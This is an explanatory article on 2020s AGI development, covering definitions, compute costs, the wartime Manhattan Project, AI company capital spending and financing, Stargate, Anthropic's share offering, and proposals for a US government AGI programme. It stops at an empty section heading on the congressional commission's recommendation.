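# Corporate and government efforts to build AGI in the 2020s, and the proposal for a US Manhattan Project

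## What do AGI and the Manhattan Project refer to in this debate?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does at least as well as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the 2020s some of the world's most valuable companies set out to build it. From 2024 on, some analysts and a commission that advises the US Congress urged the government to run or fund a crash programme with the same aim. Their model was the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Neither term has a settled meaning, so people who want "a Manhattan Project for AGI" may disagree about what it should build, who should own it and how much it should cost.

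### AGI and superintelligence

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose top recommendation is a Manhattan Project-like programme, defines AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every area of thinking and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds" whatever the task. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defined AGI since its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

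OpenAI's definition covers most work, weighted by what people pay for it, and compares the machine with humans in general. The commission's covers every task and compares the machine with the best humans. Only OpenAI requires autonomy, the ability to complete work without someone directing it. A system that could replace most accountants, programmers and lawyers but wrote poor novels and was worse at geometry than the best mathematicians would count as AGI under OpenAI's definition but not the commission's. A forecast that AGI will arrive by some year therefore means little until the forecaster says which definition it uses.

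The commission's sentence contains two definitions of AGI, and its second half describes what most people in the field call superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Read literally, the commission's programme for AGI would therefore end in superintelligence. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), Guy Zidkia, who runs an AI company, defines superintelligence in almost the words the commission used for AGI, as intelligence beyond the best human minds in virtually every field. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw "artificial superintelligence", but the summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies that name to any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most researchers would call such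 a system AGI, so the bill would forbid AGI as well.

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes and existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term, according to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). SI covers exactly what federal law already defined as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people give it. The term in an official document can therefore refer to something as simple as a spam filter. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders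 US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

A federal announcement about Super Intelligence may thus concern ordinary software. Giella found that the Department of Energy promised awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the dozen projects it listed still had "AI" in their names, including a tool for reasoning about what lies underground. Governor Gavin Newsom, however, ordered California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve SI for models at or near superintelligence in the older sense. If Lieu is right, Congress and the White House will use SI to mean different things. Spelling helps a little in telling the two meanings apart, because companies and researchers usually write "superintelligence" as one lowercase word, while the order uses two capitalized words.

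### How companies make a model, and what it takes

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose results depend on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, a computer feeds the network a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. The computer then works out which small change to each weight would have raised the probability of the fragment that actually follows, and shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. In later stages, developers give the model problems in mathematics, programming or office work, score its attempts, and adjust the weights to make successful behaviour more common. The finished model is a file of numbers, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

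The work is simple and there is an enormous amount of it. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate the total for the text-prediction stage with a rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of text fragments)

About two of the six operations make the guess, and the other four work out the corrections. A network with a trillion weights that trains on ten trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Prediction has improved fairly regularly as networks and their training text have grown, across a very wide range of sizes, so companies that want a more capable model have kept buying more computing power, or compute. Better methods also matter a good deal, but developers need compute to find and test them.

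*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that of Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 4 × 10²⁶. Grok 3's was the largest known training run when the analysis was written in July 2025. If its chips do useful work 40% of the time, as Berg and Ho assume, a company needs about 117,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to finish a run of that size in 100 days. At Berg and Ho's price for computing power, this hardware costs over $5 billion. It draws roughly 150 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 120,000 American homes.

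AI companies with enough money can get chips faster than they can get electricity. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, while power plants of more than three gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build. Proposals for a government programme therefore devote much of their length to power stations, grid connections and priority access to equipment.

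### The original Manhattan Project

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and physicists elsewhere quickly saw that the discovery might lead to a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build one. The American government spent little on the research for two years. Then British scientists calculated that a few kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and in October 1941 Roosevelt approved a serious effort. In the summer of 1942 he assigned construction to the Army Corps of Engineers, which set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August and named it after the location of its first offices. Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had been supervising the Pentagon's construction, took command in September. The project tested the first bomb on July 16, 1945, and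 the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the project at the start of 1947.

The hard part was getting the explosive material. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and it is chemically identical to the rest. The alternative, plutonium, hardly exists in nature, so the project had to make it in reactors, which nobody had yet built. Groves could not tell which method would work, so he paid for several at once. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plants separated uranium using magnets, diffusion through fine barriers, and heat. At Hanford in Washington State, reactors produced plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the weapons.

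The Army commanded the Manhattan Project, but private industry did most of the work. DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak subsidiary, operated the magnetic separation plant, Union Carbide operated the diffusion plant, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The government owned the sites but did not nationalise these firms, which continued their other business. The workforce peaked in mid-1944 at nearly 130,000 people, about two thirds of them construction workers.

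By the end of 1945, the Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion. Over 80% of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only about 4% went to the laboratory at Los Alamos, the part best known from films and novels. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service comparison, put the total at $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Prices have since risen by about half, so the total would be a little over $30 billion today.

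That sum is modest relative to the 2026 economy, and people who want to convey the size of the effort usually give its share of national income instead. In its most expensive year, the project took 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Berg and Ho calculate that the same share of 2025 GDP would be about $122 billion. "On the scale of the Manhattan Project" can therefore mean a little over $30 billion in total or about $120 billion in a single year, depending on whether the speaker adjusts for inflation or for economic growth.

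The Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon, is often used in the same comparisons as the peaceful alternative to the Manhattan Project. It lasted longer and cost more, at $98 billion in 2008 dollars over 14 budget years by Stine's count. Its spending also peaked at about 0.4% of GDP. Berg and Ho's higher figure of 0.8%, equivalent to $244 billion a year today, includes NASA's whole budget at the time.

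The Manhattan Project needed priority access to supplies as well as money, because the war economy was short of steel, copper and skilled labour. Within days of his appointment, Groves got permission to use the AAA priority rating, otherwise kept for emergencies, to put the project's orders ahead of everyone else's when lower ratings failed. Copper was so scarce that the Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to use instead in the magnets at Oak Ridge. The commission that proposed the AGI programme wanted a modern equivalent, the "DX" rating, which is the highest in the system that gives the Pentagon's orders precedence over other customers'.

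Groves also let workers know as little as possible beyond what they needed for their own tasks, so thousands of people at Oak Ridge ran machines without knowing their purpose. Officials hid the spending inside larger military budgets, and only a few members of Congress knew what it was for. As a senator, Harry Truman had agreed to keep his inquiry into war spending away from the project. He received a full account of it only in April 1945, about two weeks after becoming president.

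The project kept its secrets from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information from Los Alamos, and George Koval did so from Oak Ridge. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Historians commonly estimate that the spies saved Soviet scientists a year or two.

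The United States had justified its hurry by pointing to Germany's progress toward a bomb. In late 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies into Europe found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned around that time, but almost all the other scientists stayed. The United States used the bomb on Japan, which had never been a serious competitor in building one.

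### What people may mean by the phrase

The wartime Manhattan Project combined at least five features. Someone who calls for a similar project for AGI may want all of them or only one or two, and each comes in weaker and stronger versions.

| Feature | In the 1940s | Possible forms in an AGI programme |
|---|---|---|
| State initiative | Roosevelt ordered the work, the Army directed it and the government owned the plants | From contracts with existing companies to a laboratory that the state owns |
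| Pooled resources | One commander controlled the scientists, materials and factories | From a shared data centre to a merger of the companies' chips, staff and model weights |
| Scale | 0.4% of GDP in the peak year | From extra funds for research to hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| Secrecy | Divided knowledge and hidden budgets | From better protection of model weights to a fully classified project |
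| A race against an enemy | Germany, until late 1944 | Usually China |

Berg and Ho wanted to estimate how much compute such a programme could gather, so they chose the first three: the US government starts the project, it consolidates the private sector's AI resources, and investment reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They left open how secret it would be and how far it would rely on companies. The commission instead asked Congress to start and fund a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, with priority access to supplies and long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. Its recommendation named no sum, and neither of the measures it specified would require rival companies to pool their chips or work in secret.

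A government can adopt any of these features separately. It could pay for data centres and let competing companies use them, or impose military secrecy on those companies without funding them.

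## How much are companies spending to build AGI, and who pays?

Companies have outspent the Manhattan Project without a government programme. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta (Facebook's owner) and Oracle own much of the computing capacity behind the leading AI models. Together they plan to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2024. Some of this money goes towards building AGI and some towards serving current customers, and the same chips can be used for both.

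### Capital expenditure since 2024

Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years, here mostly chips, data centres and power equipment. The 2024 and 2025 figures in the table come from the companies' accounts. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the 2026 forecasts for the four largest spenders after those companies published third-quarter results in October.

| Company | 2024 ($bn) | 2025 ($bn) | 2026 forecast ($bn) |
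|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | about 50 |
| Total, rounded | 260 | 435 | 770–790 |

Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its 2024 and 2025 figures are sums of the quarters in each calendar year. Oracle's figures are for financial years ending in May, and its 2026 figure is a forecast made in December 2025.

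The companies have mostly raised their forecasts. In January 2026 the four largest spenders expected to invest a combined total of a little over $640 billion that year; by October they expected $720–740 billion. Microsoft was the only one to cut its plan in October, by $5 billion, because other firms were late in delivering capacity. The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars.

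The five companies' spending in 2026 is about 2.4% of US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, and spending on Apollo at no more than 0.8%. At their third-quarter pace, the four largest spenders invest as much as the entire Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation, about every two weeks.

That comparison somewhat overstates the AI effort. The companies also build outside the United States, and about a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending went to things other than its cloud business, such as warehouses. But even if only half of the total were for AI in the United States, that half would still be three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Epoch AI put investment in AI data centres alone at over $300 billion, about 1% of GDP, by the end of 2025.

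The table excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they rent most of their compute. Adding their rental bills to the total would count the same chips twice. Anthropic's payments to Google, for example, help cover what Google spent on the hardware.

### Where the money comes from

For years the largest technology companies paid for data centres out of what they earned from advertising, shopping and software, but those earnings are no longer quite enough. By Fitzgerald's count, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow (the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure) of $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

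Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash that quarter, and its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). It borrowed $28.7 billion, sold $12.4 billion of new shares and bought none back. Much of the shortfall was due to timing, because Alphabet had $17.4 billion tied up in inventories of its own AI chips, unpaid customer bills and similar items. Otherwise, cash from operations would have covered the quarter's investment. Still, free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, and Google had already announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

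Some borrowing does not appear on the companies' own balance sheets. Meta owns 20% of two data centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, and has agreed to fund the same share of their combined expected cost of $41 billion. It has also agreed to rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Its partners provide the other $33 billion or so, mostly backed by Meta's promise to pay rent. Oracle has less profit to draw on than its larger rivals, so it told investors in February 2026 that it would raise $45–50 billion that year by borrowing and selling shares.

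Frontier companies without an older business to fund them rely on investors' money as well as revenue. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank had promised $110 billion of it. In February 2026, Elon Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX. The merger valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion and gave xAI access to SpaceX's investors.

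Some chip makers finance their own customers. Nvidia, for example, buys OpenAI shares, and OpenAI spends much of its money, directly or through cloud companies, on Nvidia chips. In October 2025 AMD, a smaller chip maker, went further and gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if it bought enough AMD chips. Such deals make it harder to tell how many chips customers would buy without the sellers' help. They also increase a chip maker's losses if a customer fails, because it loses both the orders and the investment. Another company could still use the chips, however.

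Governments pay too, through their investment funds. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, was a founding shareholder in the Stargate data centre venture and joined Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026. The Singaporean state investors GIC and Temasek also took part in that round. GIC, which helped lead it, lists the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix among the other investors. A further $15 billion was money cloud companies had already promised.

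### Stargate: $500 billion on paper

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump joined the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank at the White House to announce Stargate. The new company planned to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI and to start deploying $100 billion "immediately". No federal money was involved. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, and Oracle and MGX were the other initial shareholders.

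Musk replied that the founders did not have the money. He had a point, since press reports put the initial commitments of OpenAI and SoftBank at $19 billion each, about five times OpenAI's 2024 revenue. The founders expected to borrow most of the rest.

In practice Stargate became OpenAI's name for a collection of separately financed sites. The first, at Abilene in Texas, shows how the financing works:

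1. Crusoe, a data centre developer, puts up the buildings. It and two investment firms assembled about $15 billion for this, most of it in loans from JPMorgan.
2. Oracle rents the buildings and fills them with Nvidia chips, at a reported cost of about $40 billion.
3. OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle and pays with revenue from its customers and money from its investors.

The lenders therefore rely on Oracle's lease, and Oracle relies on OpenAI. Oracle and OpenAI's wider contract, which covers several sites, is reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years from 2027. That averages about $60 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

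By the end of 2025, OpenAI and its partners had announced American sites with over eight gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $450 billion of planned investment, but financing was well behind. Besides the financing for Abilene, banks had arranged about $38 billion for sites in Texas and Wisconsin and $18 billion for one in New Mexico. Including Abilene and Oracle's chips for it, the total was about $110 billion, a little over a fifth of the headline sum.

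Construction was further behind. In September 2025 two of Abilene's eight buildings were running. They were part of a first phase of just over 200 megawatts, about 2% of OpenAI's ten-gigawatt goal for Stargate. Crusoe planned to finish the other six buildings by mid-2026. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand the site beyond eight buildings. Oracle disputed the report.

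The project started slowly but could still succeed, because large buildings take time and the four years run to January 2029. Unlike a government budget, though, the $500 billion was a target for how much money the founders hoped to attract.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, in the largest such offering on record. The main sale was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more, which took the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that and existing shareholders got the rest (Anthropic, 2026). At the same time, seven companies paid another $26 billion for shares without ordinary voting rights: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC.

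The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, although investors had earlier talked of $2 trillion. OpenAI was still private and had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its IPO after fees. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the company says it will use the money for general corporate purposes, including compute and infrastructure. That could cover almost anything, but the company's contracts are more informative. It has already promised $900.9 billion to suppliers and landlords, nearly all of it for compute. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s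 $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

At the first year's rate, the offering would cover about 20 months of these bills. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand before the sale. Together, the two sums are more than half of what it must pay by the end of 2030. The rest must come from customers or from further borrowing and share sales.

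The $117 billion includes $12.5 billion that Google and AMD had already committed conditionally. Google had promised Anthropic up to $20 billion more on certain conditions, and the $10 billion it paid for shares counts against that promise. AMD's $2.5 billion counts against an earlier commitment of up to $5 billion, which depended on Anthropic taking delivery of AMD's chips. Anthropic got the $12.5 billion sooner and without the conditions, but it can draw that much less later.

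Broadcom supplies computing equipment to Anthropic, bought about $1 billion of its shares, and has agreed to finance part of its chip rent through as much as $42 billion of notes, a form of IOU. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. A debt that compounds at 9% a year almost doubles in eight years. This lets Anthropic use chips now and pay for them later, when it expects to be much larger. If it never gets that large, Broadcom will be among those who lose, as a supplier, lender and shareholder.

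Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that its investments "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*). It argues that it orders compute so early because data centres take years to build, and a company without compute cannot serve customers or train its next model. The size of each order is therefore a bet on demand several years ahead.

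### How much of this is for AGI?

Company accounts allow only a rough estimate of spending on AGI. Alphabet reports that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. This breakdown is by type of asset, so it doesn't separate the cost of training new models from the cost of answering customers' questions, and the same servers can do both.

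Cloud revenue roughly indicates how much of the new capacity already has paying users. Google's cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter, 103% more than a year before, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its customers include banks and retailers, but also Anthropic. Google accounts for a chip it buys to rent to Anthropic as ordinary customer service, but Anthropic may use that chip throughout its life to train a model meant to lead to AGI.

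Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research, experiments and training and about $2 billion to running models for users. The share for users has probably risen since, because OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025. It is unclear how much of the research spending counts as spending on AGI, because a better model is both the next product and, in the companies' view, a step towards AGI.

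Several companies name AGI or superintelligence as their aim. OpenAI's stated mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta wants "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone", shortly after the company put its AI researchers into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman that November, with the declared goal of "humanist superintelligence". Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in February 2025 that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot".

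Anthropic avoids both terms when it describes its legal purpose. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus, states this purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its business plan is more ambitious. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, says the core of the plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

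Executives use different words with shareholders. Fitzgerald counts how often the word "superintelligence" comes up when the big spenders report their results, and he found no uses at Amazon or Google for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon has a laboratory with AGI in its name, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, defended the spending that quarter by forecasting growth in cloud revenue.

So only part of the $800 billion counts as spending on AGI. Most of it would make financial sense as capacity to rent out, provided that demand keeps growing. The smaller part that goes into research and training is still tens of billions of dollars a year. Unlike most corporate research, this work shares its equipment with a fast-growing business, so companies can keep investing in AGI without justifying it separately.

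### Can revenue cover the cost?

Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times that of a year before. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the company lost over $8 billion on its operations in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. As Anthropic's value rose, it had to record a larger liability for notes it had issued that convert into shares. This took no cash out of the company, so headlines about a loss of over $80 billion in 2026 are misleading.

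OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025 and had reached $2 billion a month by March 2026. The company told investors in February that it planned to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. That would average about $120 billion a year, five times its annual revenue at the March rate.

If Anthropic's next four quarters matched its last one, it would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion it owes for compute and other commitments over the year. To meet its obligations through 2030 out of sales, and also pay salaries and other costs, it needs revenue to average well over $106 billion a year. Its revenue has just grown twelvefold, and much slower growth would be enough to reach that average, but it could not get there if growth stopped.

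For the big cloud companies, the bill arrives slowly. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over its expected life, a charge called depreciation. Alphabet expects servers and networking equipment to last six years, and data centres between seven and forty. If the four largest spenders all divide their money as Alphabet does, and their buildings last 20 years on average, their $730 billion of investment in 2026 adds this much to yearly costs:

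(65% × $730bn ÷ 6) + (35% × $730bn ÷ 20) ≈ $92bn

Spending a trillion dollars in 2027 would add about another $126 billion a year in costs, not counting electricity or wages. Profits reflect little of this cost so far. Alphabet's third-quarter depreciation was $8.4 billion, about a sixth of what it invested that quarter.

The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in late 2025 that two or three years was more realistic than six. If the chips last three years, the yearly cost of the 2026 investment rises from $92 billion to about $171 billion. The companies reply that old chips still earn money on less demanding work. This is plausible while capacity is scarce, but it would not be in a glut, when customers could get newer, more efficient chips for the same price.

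Recent results support the optimists. Operating profit at Google's cloud business rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year, while its revenue doubled. Jassy expects Amazon's cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described a "vertical wall of demand". These companies have an interest in sounding optimistic, but the revenue is recorded in the accounts.

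Sceptics can point out that a few frontier companies buy a large part of the new cloud capacity, and pay for it partly with money from the same cloud companies and chip makers. Axios reported that by June 2026 some business customers were looking for cheaper models or rationing their use. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% from the second quarter to the third, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing after the pace of the previous months. Meta admits that its Muse AI is expensive to run, and is counting on a more than tenfold improvement in efficiency within a year to make it profitable once sales have grown.

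Investors have also become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading on October 28 (Love and Alba, 2026, *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall*), even though its revenue for the quarter was 25% higher than a year earlier.

The evidence by the end of 2026 is enough to reject the version of the bubble argument in which hardly anyone will pay for AI, but not to show whether people will pay enough, for long enough, to justify the investment. Anthropic's commitments run to 2045, but it has been growing rapidly for only a few years. A technology can also succeed while its investors lose money, as many investors in railways in the 1840s and optical fibre in the 1990s did.

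If that happened here, shareholders and lenders would bear the first losses. Friar suggested in November 2025 that the federal government might guarantee some of the borrowing for data centres. She withdrew the remark within hours, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout. The episode is relevant to the debate over a national project because a government that rescued a frontier company could end up owning part of it without having decided to build AGI.

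### Electricity, chips and grid connections

Electricity, as well as money, limits how fast companies can build. Stargate aims to build ten gigawatts of data centers for $500 billion, or about $50 billion per gigawatt, most of it for chips and other equipment inside the buildings. At that price, the $730 billion that the four largest spenders are investing in 2026 would pay for nearly 15 gigawatts if all of it went into such sites. Running at full power, those sites would use about 3% as much electricity as the United States does now.

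Grids cannot absorb that much new demand on short notice. Before connecting a large data centre, a utility has to study the effect on its network and often has to build substations and power lines. Heavy transformers and gas turbines have waiting lists of several years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his problem was now a shortage of powered buildings rather than chips, and warned that he could end up with "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, as Crusoe does at Abilene with about 360 megawatts of gas turbines, but only if they ordered turbines early.

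AI chips are scarce because few companies make them and new factories take years to build. TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI processors and does most of the packaging, the delicate step that joins them to their memory. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the fast memory these processors need. Until new factories open, extra orders mostly raise prices and lengthen waiting times.

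The largest buyers reserve supply far in advance. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Commitments on this scale leave less supply for later buyers, including governments. A national project with a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project, about $120 billion a year, would have a sixth of what the four largest companies are investing. It would have to wait behind them for supply unless it used legal powers to take their place in the queue.

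## Who has proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and what did they ask for?

Four proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" in AI appeared in 2024 and 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the first in June 2024, and allies of Donald Trump were drafting the second a month later. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the third in November 2024. Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had earlier advised the State Department, published the fourth in April 2025. None required the state to take ownership of the AI companies.

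| | Aschenbrenner | Draft order | Commission | Gladstone AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Superintelligence | Military AI | AGI | Superintelligence |
| Owner | Probably a joint venture of companies and government | Not reported | Unstated | A public-private partnership that the Energy Department oversees |
| Who pays | Congress, with trillions of dollars | Not reported | Congress, with no sum named | Mostly investors; the government pays for security and oversight |
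| Who does the work | The leading AI companies, merged | Not reported | Companies under contract | Existing AI companies |
| Secrecy | Vetted researchers at a secure site | Not reported | Unstated | New, remote data centres and operations against foreign spies |
| Trigger | Agreement that AGI is near, plus a frightening event | Trump's return to office | None; Congress should start now | None; secure construction should start within months |

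### Aschenbrenner's forecast

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, allegedly for leaking information. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. His main claim in the chapter *The Project* is that the US government will end up in charge of building superintelligence, whether people like it or not. He describes this claim as "not normative, but descriptive".

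He predicted that by 2025 or 2026, AI would bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year in revenue. Around 2026 or 2027, frightened officials in Washington would start asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and "by late 26/27/28" one would be under way. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected superintelligence by 2030.

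Two developments would bring this about. Scientists, executives and officials would come to agree that AGI was close, as physicists gradually did about the bomb. Then some event would scare them, such as an AI helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems on its own. News that Chinese spies had penetrated the American companies might have the same effect.

Aschenbrenner based this sequence on two precedents. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in authority treated Covid as an emergency, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The government also neglected the atomic bomb at first. After Einstein's letter, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 research grant. Aschenbrenner expected the government to respond to AI just as late and clumsily, and then to act just as drastically.

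He thought a joint venture between the AI companies, the cloud companies and the government was more likely than nationalisation, though he did not rule nationalisation out. The Pentagon would deal with the venture roughly as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. This would give companies a much larger role than they have in nuclear weapons, where they may make parts but never possess a finished weapon. He also wanted more openness than there was in the original Manhattan Project. Congress would know about the project, and he suggested that the Senate confirm its senior officials.

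### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge of AGI development, and he argues separately that it should. Most of his reasons concern things he believes a private company cannot do.

His first reason is the need to keep secrets. He thinks that if Chinese intelligence made stealing a model's weights its top priority, no company could stop it without help from American intelligence agencies. Researchers would have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave, and the data centres would need physical protection that only a government can provide. He considers this reason almost enough by itself to justify the project.

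He also objects to leaving a chief executive in control of what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in existence. He argues that courts, elections and the habits of military officers have long restrained the American state, while AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". His last reason is safety, since competing companies may all rush through the most dangerous period, whereas a project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to make its systems controllable.

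These reasons do not all support the same policy. A government could impose military security on several companies, or make their executives answer to federal officials, without merging the companies or their research. Only the argument about slowing down depends on ending competition between American companies, and an agreement might do that without a merger.

Aschenbrenner wanted Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allied democracies to join the project and pool resources, as Britain and the United States did for the atomic bomb under the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. He was not confident that the government would run this well, but he thought a startup would do worse.

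### The draft order of summer 2024

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that allies of Trump, then a candidate, were drafting an executive order on AI that would launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. The draft also called for an immediate review of burdensome regulations, and for "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, was involved in the work but said the document was not its official position.

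Unlike the others, this plan calls for "Projects" in the plural. These could be separate programmes for drones, targeting or cyber operations, which would resemble ordinary weapons development and wouldn't need AGI. The plan also calls for deregulation, which suggests that its drafters wanted to pay companies and free them from rules, whereas Aschenbrenner proposed a merged laboratory. Trump's first major AI order, signed in January 2025, revoked Joe Biden's AI policies and called for an action plan, but didn't launch any Manhattan Projects.

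### What the commission recommended

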